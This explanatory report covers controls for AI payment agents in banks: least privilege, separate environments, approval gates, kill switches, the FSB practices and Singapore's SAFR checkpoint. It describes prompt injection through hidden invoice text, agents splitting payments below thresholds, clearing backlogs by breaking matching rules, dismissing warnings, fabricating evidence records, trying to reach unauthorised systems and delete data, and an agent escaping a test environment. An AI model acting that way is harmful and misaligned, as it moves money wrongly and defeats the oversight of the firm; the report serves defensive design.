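# Containing AI Agents in Financial Firms: Permissions, Separate Environments, Vendor Checks and Human Approval

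## AI agents in financial firms and the difference between containment and governance

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools, with limited human direction. Banks, brokers and insurers are connecting these agents to systems that hold customer data and move money. Containment means the technical and procedural controls that limit what an agent can reach and do. Governance means deciding whether and why a firm uses an agent, how much risk it will accept and who answers for the result. A firm that calls both "governance" can end up with extensive policies but no controls on whom its agent can pay.

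### What makes a system an agent

The model inside an agent produces only text. Software around the model gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as tools for searching the mailbox, looking up a supplier or drafting a payment. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software runs the request and returns the result as text. This repeats until the model writes that the job is finished. The agent therefore reaches a bank's systems only through that software and the credentials it holds, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let whoever holds them use a system. A limit that must hold regardless of what the model writes has to be built into the software, the credentials or the systems they give access to.

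A chatbot gives its text to a person, who decides whether to act on it. Fixed automation acts on its own, but only by following steps that a programmer specified. For example, a script might pay an invoice that matches the purchase order to within 2% and send any other invoice to a clerk. The script would send an invoice that is 8% too high to the clerk, and a chatbot could draft a query to the supplier. An agent might search the mailbox, find an email in which a manager agreed to the higher price, and propose the payment, even though nobody programmed those steps. Firms want agents for this flexibility, but it also means that nobody can list everything an agent might do by reading its code.

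The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that coordinates national financial authorities, uses a similar definition: autonomous systems that plan, reason and pursue complex goals made up of several tasks. The consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists many ways financial firms use AI in general. Banks use it for credit risk, document handling, fraud detection and internal controls, but are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in the front office. Insurers use it in claims and underwriting, payment companies in identity checks on new customers, and trading firms in portfolio work and market surveillance. Much of this is older machine learning, which scores or sorts things and leaves people or other systems to act on the results. Major banks are also increasingly embedding agents in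 fraud detection and payment workflows, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

### A payments agent, and four ways it goes wrong

Suppose a bank buys a supplier-payments agent from a vendor. The vendor hosts the agent and builds it on a model rented from an AI laboratory. The agent reads invoices and emails from suppliers, matches each invoice to a purchase order and a supplier record, and proposes 10,000 payments a month. With 21 working days in a month, that is about 480 a day, or one a minute over an eight-hour shift. At an average of $4,000 each, the proposed payments total $40 million a month.

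Prompt injection is a failure specific to systems of this kind, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email. For example, a criminal could send an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that all open invoices should be paid to the new account. A clerk who opens the file won't see the line, but the agent's software extracts all the text and passes it to the model in the same stream as the bank's own instructions. Developers can label the parts and train the model to disregard commands that arrive in documents. This helps, but the labels are also input to the model, so the format doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the invoice's text as data rather than instructions. Ordinary invoice fraud, in which a criminal gives false bank details in visible text, also works on agents.

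An agent can also misread its goal without a criminal involved. For example, a manager might tell the payments agent to clear the backlog before the end of the quarter. The agent finds that invoices with missing purchase orders are holding up the backlog, so it matches them to whichever orders look closest. This clears the backlog but breaks the firm's matching rule. The manager had assumed the rule still applied and never wrote that down.

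Agents also make ordinary mistakes. A German supplier's invoice for 12.500 euros means twelve thousand five hundred, but a system that reads the full stop as a decimal point pays 12.50 euros. Reading a decimal point as a thousands separator costs more, because the firm overpays. An agent that makes 10,000 proposals a month and gets 99.9% of them right still gets ten wrong.

Stolen credentials differ from the other cases because the agent need not malfunction. Someone who obtains the token the agent uses to log in to the payment system can send instructions to that system directly, bypassing the model. Improving the model's capabilities or behaviour does not prevent this, but limiting what the token can do helps in all four cases.

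The FSB raised much the same worries in June. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported that the FSB expected risks from autonomous AI to "materialise at great speed", including unauthorised or illegal actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. The FSB also warned that an agent could stray from what the firm intended, and that staff might not know or might be unable to step in quickly. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer's testers found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. One firm's test shows that such behaviour happens in a financial setting, but not how often it happens or whether it would lead to losses.

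### The four controls

- Permissions determine which systems, data and actions the agent's credentials open. The usual rule is least privilege, meaning only the access that the task requires and only for as long as the task requires it, so the payments agent could draft a payment but have no way to edit a supplier's bank details.
- Environment separation keeps the place where an agent runs, or where staff test it, apart from live systems, live data and the open internet. A test copy of the payments agent with made-up invoices and no route to the real payment system can fail in any way at all without moving a dollar.
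- Vendor due diligence is the set of checks a firm makes on a supplier before signing a contract and during it. For the payments agent, the bank would want to know who at the vendor can read the invoices, where the vendor stores the credentials and what it can change without telling anyone.
- An approval gate holds an agent's proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it. The bank might let small payments to known suppliers go through and have a clerk release the rest.

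Due diligence does not fit neatly in this list, because even a thorough questionnaire cannot itself stop an agent from moving money. It serves as containment only when the answers lead the bank to refuse the connection, narrow the vendor's access or keep the means to cut the vendor off. Otherwise it only provides information and belongs with governance.

### What actually stops a payment

Suppose that at 3 a.m. the payments agent follows a line of hidden text and orders a transfer of $80,000 to an account the bank has never paid.

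The bank's board has adopted a risk appetite statement that declares a low tolerance for payment fraud, and the bank has named a senior manager who is accountable for the agent. Neither measure stops the agent's $80,000 payment, though the manager will have to explain it afterward. If the payment system rejected any instruction above $10,000 sent with the agent's credential without a clerk's release, the payment would not go out, even if nobody at the bank had ever read the risk appetite statement.

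That last condition is a decent test for telling containment from governance. A containment control works on an action as it happens, whether or not anyone remembers the policy, while governance works on people, mostly before and after. The test also helps identify measures that sound technical but contain nothing. In its response to the FSB's draft, JPMorgan Chase recommended traceability, by which it meant that a firm can monitor what an agent did and on what basis: which tools it called, which memory it read and what triggered it. The bank wanted this partly to detect an agent reaching for resources outside its scope of authority. Such a record is valuable, especially after an incident, but a log alone doesn't stop a payment. It becomes containment only if an entry in it triggers an automatic halt before the money leaves. JPMorgan Chase seems right to have treated "Environmental Constraints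 and Containment" under a separate heading.

Governance still matters, because someone had to choose the $10,000 limit, and no engineer could have derived it from the code. Suppose that 5% of the agent's payments exceed $10,000 and 60% exceed $1,000, and that a clerk needs three minutes to check a payment properly.

| Clerk must release payments above | Payments to check each month | Clerk hours each month | Value that leaves with no person looking |
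|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 500 | 25 | about $21 million |
| $1,000 | 6,000 | 300 | about $1.6 million |

(The last column assumes that payments under $1,000 average $400 and those between the two limits average $3,500.) The lower limit exposes far less money, but it requires two full-time clerks, each checking more than 140 payments a day, and it is unclear whether they would still check the 140th properly. To choose between the limits, the bank has to decide how much loss it will bear, how much it will pay to avoid that loss and how long suppliers can wait. These are decisions about risk appetite, so the people accountable for the outcome should make them.

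A payment limit needs both governance and containment. Someone with authority chooses the amount, and the payment system enforces it. If a bank has a good policy but no limit in the system, the system won't stop an improper payment at three in the morning. A limit that no one is responsible for can fail more slowly. For example, someone might raise it to $100,000 in December to pay a large, genuine invoice, with no one assigned to lower it afterward. The following June, the system would still be enforcing the limit, but it would allow an $80,000 payment.

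### How the FSB's twelve practices divide

The most prominent international guidance on this subject is the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) list of 12 sound practices, published in draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. It has little legal weight. The FSB describes the list as a menu, says it does not intend to set an international standard, and tells firms to apply the practices in proportion to their size and complexity and to how critical the function is. Firms that follow the list must still comply with local law. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted of the draft that the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, although some of the practices would help with those risks. The FSB still wants firms to use the list. *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters,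 points to the FSB's call for boards and senior managers to draw on the findings when they decide on strategy, technology and risk.

Four of the practices concern the organisation as a whole, and eight concern a particular AI system, from selection to monitoring. This division does not match the one between governance and containment. The list below gives all twelve under the names that DIGIT uses for the final version, with the three-in-the-morning test applied to each. The applications to the payments agent and the verdicts are an interpretation, not the FSB's own.

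| Practice | For the payments agent | Does it stop the $80,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether an agent should handle payments at all | No |
| 2. Governance and accountability | A named manager answers for the agent | No |
| 3. AI risk management | The bank records the agent and its risks | No |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | The bank revisits its rules as the technology changes | No |
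| 5. Risk assessment | Staff rate the agent by the harm it could do | No, but the rating should set the limits |
| 6. Technology selection | The bank asks whether a fixed script would do | Only if it picks the script |
| 7. Data governance | Supplier records are accurate and secure | Only if a check compares the account with them |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | The agent shows which invoice lies behind each proposal | No, but it helps a clerk who is looking |
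| 9. Performance management | Staff test the agent and monitor its errors | Only if an alarm halts it in time |
| 10. Human oversight | A clerk releases large payments | Yes, if the payment waits and the clerk notices |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | The bank restricts credentials and separates systems | Yes, if the restrictions cover this action |
| 12. Third-party risk management | The bank checks the vendor and plans for its failure | Only if the checks led it to restrict the vendor's access |

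Most of the practices concern governance, and containment is concentrated in practices 10 and 11. That emphasis is reasonable for a document whose main readers are boards and senior managers, but a firm could make an honest effort on nine or ten of the twelve practices and still have no control that acts directly on a payment. No practice is devoted to permissions, arguably the most basic control on an agent. The text does address them, however. The Standard reported that the June draft called for boundaries on what agents can do and for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set threshold.

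### What changed in the final text

The FSB toughened its guidance on agents between June and October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the final guidance calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that determine when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB attributed the changes to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. DIGIT adds that the revisions also covered documentation, transparency and third-party risk.

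The call for triggers changes little in substance, since the draft already had approval thresholds, but the form is useful. A firm can agree to "maintain effective oversight" and then do nothing. A trigger has to be a condition that software can evaluate, such as a specific amount, a new account or a change of bank details. To write one, the firm has to put the governance decision and the containment control in the same line of configuration.

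This also shifts the emphasis slightly from the spring. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives of the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop. The Asian Banker described the June recommendations on oversight as shaped by the limits of what human review can achieve at scale. How much approval to require remains in dispute, but accountability and approval are not substitutes for each other.

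The draft had recommended that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". According to The Express Tribune, the FSB also removed this, and instead asks firms to recognise that an agent does not reason like a person and may interpret the goals a firm sets in unexpected ways.

The dropped phrase was partly right. An employee has an individual login, a job description, a supervisor and a date on which access ends, and an agent should have all of these. Many firms would improve their controls just by giving each agent its own credential instead of one borrowed from a member of staff. But controls on employees work for reasons that don't carry over to agents. A payments clerk who finds a note in an invoice saying "ignore your manager and pay this account" knows to obey the manager. The clerk also knows the unwritten rules, gets uneasy when something looks wrong, and wants to keep the job. Much of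 a bank's internal control relies on these unstated facts. Policies work because people read them and fear the consequences of a breach, whereas an agent has no job to lose. A firm that manages an agent as a junior colleague will tend to rely on governance, in the form of instructions and accountability, where it needs a limit that holds whatever the agent does. That would be sufficient reason for the FSB to delete the phrase, though it may have had others.

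### What binds firms now

Very little of what regulators have written about agents is binding. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body for US brokers, observed in its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report that agents may act without a person validating or approving the action, may go beyond the scope and authority that the user intended, and may take so many steps that the firm struggles to trace the outcome afterwards. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to put a person in the loop, how to track what the agent does and what guardrails should restrict it. Three of those four suggestions relate to the controls above, and tracking is the traceability that JPMorgan Chase had in mind. These observations create no new duties. Brokers are bound by older FINRA rules that don't mention agents but apply whatever technology a firm uses, and the duty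 to supervise the business covers work that the firm gives to software as well as to staff.

US bank supervisors' guidance on model risk sets out how a bank should test, document and monitor the quantitative models behind its decisions. The agencies revised it in April 2026 and left agentic AI out of scope, so it covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not an agent that proposes payments. A bank using such an agent must still operate safely and soundly, and an examiner can still object if the agent has no limits on it.

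## How permissions, separate environments and approval gates work

Suppose the payments agent opens an invoice for $8,400 from the company that cleans the bank's branches. The company did the work and the purchase order matches. But a criminal who broke into the company's mailbox has added hidden text to the invoice with details of a new bank account, and the agent drafts a payment to that account. The amount is below the bank's $10,000 limit, so no clerk has to release it. Permissions, environment separation and approval gates could each stop this payment, but each could also let it through without malfunctioning.

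### Permissions

The payment system checks the credential submitted with each draft to identify the sender before accepting it. If the agent logs in with a clerk's password, the system can't tell the agent's drafts from the clerk's, and the bank can't shut out one without the other. The FSB's June draft therefore has firms assign each agent its own documented identifier. In some cases, JPMorgan Chase would also record which person, program or other agent started, approved or supervised the agent.

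The system then decides what this identity may do. Under role-based access, the bank defines a role such as "payment drafter", lists the actions it permits and assigns it to the agent. Roles are easy to audit, but they don't adjust to circumstances such as the time of day. Context-based access adds conditions that the system checks at each request. For example, the agent might be able to draft a payment only if it is against an open purchase order and nobody has changed the supplier's record in the past ten days. The FSB's draft recommends a version of this for agents, in which software grants, changes or withdraws access in real time according to behaviour, location and the security of the device.

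An agent often acts on authority delegated by a user. For example, a junior clerk might ask the payments agent to look up a director's expenses, which the agent is allowed to read but the clerk is not. If the system checks only the agent's rights, the clerk can access everything the agent can. The usual remedy is to issue a credential that names both the agent and the user, and to allow a request only if both have the right to make it.

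According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent's acts count as those of a legal person. A bank may therefore still have to argue about who bears a loss, even if it has recorded the delegation perfectly in its login system.

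Most modern systems carry these rights in a token, a string of characters that a login service issues and the payment system accepts in place of a password. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. A key that is valid for a year works for about six months on average after it is stolen, and a ten-minute token works for about five minutes. But a short lifetime protects only against theft. An agent that is following hidden text in an invoice still has a valid token, and the login service will issue another when it expires.

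Expiry also matters when the bank wants to withdraw authority. Many systems check only that a token is genuine and in date, so an agent can keep using one until it expires, even after the bank has cancelled the delegation behind it. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a person who loses authority halfway through a task stops, whereas an agent with no route for escalation carries on. If the manager who authorised a payment run leaves the bank at noon, the payment system should detect this before making the 12.01 payment, which requires checking the delegation again at each payment.

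Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. The payments agent needs to read one mailbox, the supplier records and the purchase orders, and to create drafts. It does not need to release payments, edit bank details, delete files or log in to the payroll system. Withholding each of these rights rules out a kind of failure, whatever the model writes. The FSB's draft also applies the principle to sub-agents, so a payments agent that delegates invoice reading to a second agent should not pass on its payment rights. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* explains that the consequences of using an agent depend on its access and the controls around it as well as on the model's capability.

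The principle is harder to apply to agents than to fixed automation, because nobody can list in advance what an agent will need. A bank can start with a narrow set of rights, log the requests that the system refuses, and add rights when a refusal blocked legitimate work. Firms are tempted to grant broad access instead, because each refusal causes a visible delay, while an unnecessary permission causes no trouble until someone exploits it.

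### The confused deputy

The permissions above might not stop the $8,400 payment, because the agent has its own identity, the right role and a valid token, and drafting payments to suppliers is its job. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without access induces a program with legitimate access to use it harmfully.

The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

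Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry the authority of whoever made it. The compiler would then have used the user's rights to write the user's output file, and the write would have failed. With the payments agent, a request in an invoice would carry the sender's authority, and a supplier has no right to choose where the bank sends money. But nothing in the agent's payment request reliably shows whether the bank's instructions or the invoice led to it. Software around the model has to track this instead, for example by marking everything from an email as untrusted and refusing to let it fill the account field.

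A simpler fix is to remove the account field. The payment system could accept only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount from the agent, and take the bank account from a supplier record that the agent can't edit. The $8,400 would then go to the real cleaning company, whatever the hidden text contained. This applies least privilege to the contents of an action as well as to the action itself, and it is probably the most useful single change to the example. The supplier record could still be attacked, though. Suppliers do change bank accounts, so somebody has to update the record, and an agent that has read the hidden text might ask a clerk to do so. The bank then depends on the clerk phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

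Even a good permission system can't determine whether a particular payment is right. A permission covers a class of actions, such as drafting payments to approved suppliers. Whether a particular invoice should be paid depends on facts outside the permission system, such as whether the supplier did the work, whether the bank has already paid and whether the account belongs to the supplier. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, describes cases in which the agent's access token is valid, the payment message passes verification, the delegation exists and the agent is on the approved list, yet the instruction is wrong. For example, the bank may have approved one agent while another sends the payment, or the destination account may have gone onto a risk list since the approval. The bank therefore also needs to check whether "this exact instruction"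 may settle now.

A bank could keep adding conditions to a permission until it allowed only a single $8,400 payment to a specific account for a specific invoice. Whoever issued the permission would then need to know that the payment was correct, and would in effect be approving it.

### Separate environments

Separate environments limit what the agent can reach, whatever permissions it has within each one. Software teams normally keep at least three. Programmers change the agent's instructions and tools in the development environment. Testers run the new version in a test environment with invented invoices and a dummy payment system. Only the live environment connects to real suppliers and real money, and a change should reach it only after someone other than the programmer who made it has approved its release.

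A tester could run a copy of the cleaning invoice through the test environment and watch the agent draft a payment to the wrong account. The FSB's draft recommends observing agents in such controlled environments before deployment. It also suggests limiting an agent's contact with outside systems and other agents until the firm is confident that it can interact safely. Test results apply only to the version that the bank tested. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the live agent may behave differently even though the bank has released nothing new. The bank can ask the vendor to keep the current model version in place until the bank has tested the next one.

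Within each environment, engineers also isolate the agent from other software on the same computer. A container packages a program with the files it needs and restricts its view of the rest of the machine. Containers start quickly and use few resources, but all containers on a machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may break out and reach the other containers. A virtual machine runs its own operating system on simulated hardware, so escaping it normally requires a flaw in the simulation software, which usually offers fewer ways to attack. This extra protection takes more memory and time. It is most valuable for agents that write and run their own code, since they can try far more things than an agent restricted to a few fixed tools.

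No isolation method is perfect. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as The Express Tribune reported.

Separation also fails when environments share credentials. If a programmer copies the live payment token into the test environment to get a test working, tests with invented invoices can trigger real payments. Each environment needs its own credentials, and live systems should reject credentials from any other environment. Copying live data into the test environment creates a less obvious risk of exposing it, because test systems usually have looser access rules and more users.

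Backups need the same treatment because an agent may try to delete data, as one did during a test in the FSB's case study of a life insurer. If the credential that can delete the supplier records can also delete their backups, one mistake can destroy both. The bank can keep the backups in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't access, on storage that blocks changes for a set period, and practise restoring from them. Backups can restore the supplier records, but they can't recover the $8,400.

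### Each connection is also an opening

The safest environment would have no connections, but an agent in it couldn't pay anybody. Engineers therefore block all outgoing connections by default and list the exceptions. This stops a hijacked agent from sending files to a server that isn't on the list, but it offers much less protection against misuse of the listed connections, and the payments agent needs several of those.

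| Connection | Why the agent needs it | What else can pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | To read invoices | Hidden instructions come in |
| Supplier and order records | To match invoices | Confidential prices and bank details reach the model |
| The AI laboratory's model | To choose the next step | Invoice text leaves the bank with every request |
| Outgoing email | To query an invoice | Data leaves in an ordinary message |
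| Payment system | To submit a payment | Money goes to the wrong account |

In the $8,400 case, the hidden text enters through one of these connections, the mailbox, and the payment leaves through another, the payment system. A network filter would not block either, because both destinations are approved and the amount of traffic is ordinary.

Lists of approved destinations can also allow more than they appear to. A bank might approve the address of a large cloud storage service because it keeps its invoices there. Criminals can rent space under the same address, and a filter that checks only the address will let the agent upload files to their space as well as the bank's. To prevent this, the filter must also check which account the agent is using.

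Engineers can't remove the connections in the table, but they can narrow them. The agent may not need outgoing email if it can leave queries for a clerk to send. The link to supplier records can be read-only, and it can omit bank details if the payment system fills them in.

The link to the payment system is the most important to narrow. The FSB's draft suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems so that a person has to execute the payment. An IMF note on agentic AI in payments applies the idea more generally, with separate layers for forming an intention, authorising it and settling the payment. The model's flexibility is useful in the first layer, where the agent works out what an invoice is for, but rule-based safeguards remain essential in the other two. In the example, the agent would place a draft payment in a queue and have no connection to the payment system. A small,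 fixed program would pick up the draft, test it and pass it on.

This design prevents many attacks, such as tampering with the payment system's settings. But the queue still carries an account number and an amount, and either can be wrong. Restricting the queue to payments doesn't keep out bad ones, because they have the same form as good ones.

### Approval gates and the time they take

An approval gate adds a person who can review the individual payment. Banks used such gates long before AI. Under dual authorisation, two people with separate credentials must approve an action, so no employee can send money alone. The FSB's draft lists single or dual approval, together with an audit trail, for agents' larger transactions, especially those involving customers' funds.

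Introducing an agent can weaken an existing approval gate without anyone intending it. Suppose one clerk enters each payment and another releases it. If an agent replaces the first clerk, the workflow still has two steps and two logins, but only one person looks at the payment. A bank that wants two people to check large payments has to add another person.

The simplest gate requires a person to approve every action, which soon takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a bank's agent proposes 10,000 payments a month. A clerk who spends 30 seconds on each, enough to compare the name and amount with an invoice, would need about 83 hours, or half a working month. A proper check taking three minutes per payment would need 500 hours, or three full-time clerks.

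If 400 of the payments exceed £50,000, requiring approval for only those takes 3.3 hours a month at 30 seconds each, or 20 hours at three minutes each. The bank has time to review them carefully, and even to review each one twice. But the other 9,600 payments then go out without human review. If they average £3,000, they total £28.8 million a month.

Someone who knows the threshold can also stay beneath it. Three payments of £40,000 move £120,000 without triggering the gate. The agent might split a payment with no criminal involved, if its goal is to pay suppliers on time and its records show that payments under £50,000 go out sooner. One answer is to apply the threshold to a running total, such as everything paid to one account in the past 30 days. The second £40,000 payment would then trigger a review. Genuine invoices from any supplier that sends many small bills would also trigger reviews,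 which means more hours of checking.

A thief with many accounts can get around the running total too. Twenty payments of £40,000 to 20 accounts move £800,000, and no account passes £50,000. To limit such losses, the bank needs a daily cap on the agent's small payments to all accounts combined. These payments come to about £1.37 million on an average working day, so a cap of £2 million would rarely interfere with business. It would not prevent the theft, and a thief who acted before the day's genuine payments could take the whole £2 million. But it is the only rule in this example that limits the total loss in a day.

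Reviewing a random sample takes little time but is unlikely to catch a single fraudulent payment. A clerk who checks 2% of the small payments before they go out reviews 192 a month, which takes 1.6 hours at 30 seconds each. Any one fraudulent payment has a 2% chance of being checked. If there are 20, the chance that the clerk checks at least one is about 33%. Sampling is better suited to finding repeated errors, such as the misread decimal point.

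Amount is only one possible trigger for approval, and it is the wrong one for the cleaning invoice. A gate on every first payment to an account would hold the $8,400 but let through routine payments of the same size. If 1% of the payments agent's 10,000 proposals go to new or changed accounts, a clerk would have 100 to check a month, which takes five hours at three minutes each. That seems worth the time, as long as the clerk confirms the account with the supplier instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

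The approval also has to apply to the exact payment that leaves. *Payment Execution Finality* points out that after someone has approved one payment message, standard payment messages don't stop a second valid one that differs in an important field. If the clerk approves a payment and the agent then changes the account number, the payment system should treat the result as a new payment. Engineers can enforce this by computing a short code from all the fields at approval and rejecting any instruction that doesn't produce the same code. The approval should work only once, so nobody can send the same payment twice.

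Finally, the bank has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request, such as at 3 a.m. when the clerk is asleep. A gate that releases the payment after an hour without a reply only delays it, so the default should be to keep holding the payment.

### Hard blocks, soft warnings and kill switches

A hard block stops an action, while a soft warning can be dismissed by the user. A hard block on payments to accounts missing from the supplier records would stop the $8,400 payment, but it would also stop every genuine payment to a supplier that changed banks last week. Staff would complain, and somebody with a separate credential would need the power to make exceptions. Soft warnings are less disruptive, but they work only if the user takes them seriously.

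A soft warning, which the sender can override, is even less effective when the sender is an agent. Suppose the payment system replies that the account doesn't match the supplier record and that the sender can resubmit the payment with a confirmation. A clerk might stop and think, but an agent processes the reply as more text and may simply write the confirmation to complete the task. A warning meant for a person should therefore go to a person, and the agent's credential should not allow it to dismiss the warning.

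A kill switch stops the agent itself. The FSB's draft uses the term broadly, for anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from automatic to human operation. When the bank stops the payments agent, it also has to freeze the queue, because drafts may already be waiting there, and make the payment system reject the agent's token, because someone else may hold it. The switch needs to be somewhere the agent can't reach, and the staff on duty need the authority to use it without calling a meeting.

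How much a kill switch saves depends on how fast the agent can act. At its normal pace of one payment a minute, averaging $4,000 each, the agent would send about $40,000 during a ten-minute delay. If it were hijacked and the payment system accepted ten payments a second, it could send 6,000 payments in that time, or $24 million at the same average. A limit of two payments a minute would allow only 20 payments in ten minutes. Because payments above $10,000 wait for a clerk, those 20 could total at most $200,000. The rate limit costs the bank almost nothing and gives the person at the switch time to stop the agent before losses become large.

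A task that stops halfway can also cause errors. If the connection drops after an agent sends a payment, the agent may have no confirmation that it went through and may send it again. JPMorgan Chase recommends testing whether an agent can recognise such conditions, avoid repeated retries, and pause or hand the work to a person. The payment system can help prevent duplicates by requiring a unique reference for each payment and ignoring requests that reuse one.

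### Singapore's runtime check

A bank can use software as a middle option between a gate that reviews everything and a threshold that misses most payments. A runtime check automatically tests a proposed action against written rules just before the action takes effect. The most detailed public design for financial agents is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a white paper that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published on 3 July 2026. The central bank wrote it with eight companies, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

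SAFR checks an agent's proposed actions before they are carried out. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that each action arrives in a "governance envelope", a structured record of the proposed action, the reasons for it and the supporting evidence. The software looks up the agent in a register, then retrieves the relevant rules from a repository, which can hold the firm's policies, legal requirements, product rules and the user's own instructions. A "disposition engine" applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes. An append-only, tamper-evident log records the decision.

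The outcomes below are SAFR's. The rules are invented for the payments agent.

| Outcome | What happens to the payment | A rule the bank might write |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | It goes out | Known account, amount matches the order, below $10,000 |
| Observe | It goes out with a flag for review | As above, but the supplier has billed twice its usual amount |
| Escalate | It waits for a person | The account differs from the supplier record |
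| Deny | The software rejects it | The agent is not in the register |

Under these rules, the $8,400 payment waits for a clerk while thousands of ordinary payments go through. The main attraction of the design is that people spend their time on payments that are unusual for a stated reason. "Observe" is a weaker control than it may appear, because the money has gone by the time anyone reads the flag, so it suits actions that the bank can reverse.

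SAFR uses five factors to set the outcome, according to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), a commentary from a software vendor that seeks to sell banks the underlying monitoring. The factors are reversibility, the sum at stake, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how new or anomalous the action is. Boksic rightly notes that software can recognise an anomaly only if the bank already has a record of what is normal.

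Some of SAFR's checks give a definite answer, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit. Others assess the quality of the agent's evidence and often produce only a probability. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated prompt injection could lead an agent to fabricate an internally consistent record of its steps. In the cleaning case, the envelope might include a false note that the supplier confirmed the new account by phone, and a rule that looks for a confirmation note would then pass the payment. The check is much stronger if its software reads the supplier record directly and ignores the agent's description of it.

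How a firm installs the checkpoint matters for the same reason. Fintech News Singapore describes two options. In native integration, the agent produces the governance record before each action. In the gateway model, separate software intercepts the agent's outgoing requests. The gateway looks safer for payments, because an agent with no other route to the payment system can't skip the check. The gateway may have less information about the reason for a payment, but the supplier record and purchase order should usually be enough to judge it.

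SAFR also covers the step where a payment goes to a person for review. The white paper describes escalation today as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. A clerk who gets the same kinds of evidence in the same layout each time, along with the rule that paused the payment, at least knows where to start the review.

*MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards*, a law firm commentary from Charltons Quantum, calls the checkpoint the machine-speed equivalent of having a second person approve. The comparison is right about the checkpoint's place in the process but overstates what the software can do. A second person may know that the cleaning company's owner has just retired, or may find the tone of an email odd, while software applies only the tests that somebody thought to include. If nobody wrote a rule about changed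 accounts, SAFR's engine would execute the $8,400 payment automatically and record it in detail.

*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a Barclays research system that "reads the mind" of agents built on language models and flags those about to do something risky. Such a flag might catch a case that no rule about actions covers. To contain an agent, the flag would have to trigger a pause, and the bank would need to know how often the system flags harmless payments. If agents made 10,000 harmless payments a month, a false alarm rate of 5% would send 500 of them to a clerk.

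SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and does not anticipate future guidance. Charltons Quantum still expects inspectors in Singapore to ask about it, because earlier voluntary frameworks there came to shape supervision. Firms have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, wealth management and client engagement. These uses suggest that the design is practical, but they don't measure how many bad payments it stops.

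### JPMorgan Chase's design

JPMorgan Chase's response to the FSB, dated 22 July 2026, describes how a large bank would combine these controls. The bank would not automatically trust the agent, the user, the documents the agent retrieves, the results its tools return or the other agents it deals with. Software would check each action, while it is in progress, against the agent's approved purpose and delegated authority. The bank argues that checks made before deployment may not be enough because some of an agent's behaviour is determined only as it runs.

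The bank would sort actions by their consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect outside the firm. Depending on the risk, it would prohibit some, require one or two people to approve others, and attach extra controls to the rest. This would handle the $8,400 payment better than a dollar threshold. The sum is small, but a payment to a criminal's account is hard to reverse, and that alone could justify requiring a person to approve it.

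As a backup to these boundaries, the bank would keep the means to halt or restrict an agent or revoke its access. It would also keep records that let investigators reconstruct who authorised an action and how that authority passed from one agent to another, and review approval patterns for signs that staff were routinely approving proposals without examining them. The bank regards human review as important for irreversible or high-impact actions, but it also wants automatic controls because it accepts that human review has practical limits.

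The design closely resembles SAFR, but JPMorgan Chase helped to write SAFR, so the resemblance is weak evidence that two institutions reached the same answer independently. The response describes a framework that the bank is still building for more advanced agents it expects to use later, and it contains no figures on how the controls perform. The bank submitted the response to the FSB, whose guidance will influence the bank's own supervisors, so its repeated request that the FSB avoid requiring any particular control is unsurprising. The request has some merit because a rule written around today's tools could become outdated, but a bank allowed to choose controls based on its own risk assessment might choose too few.

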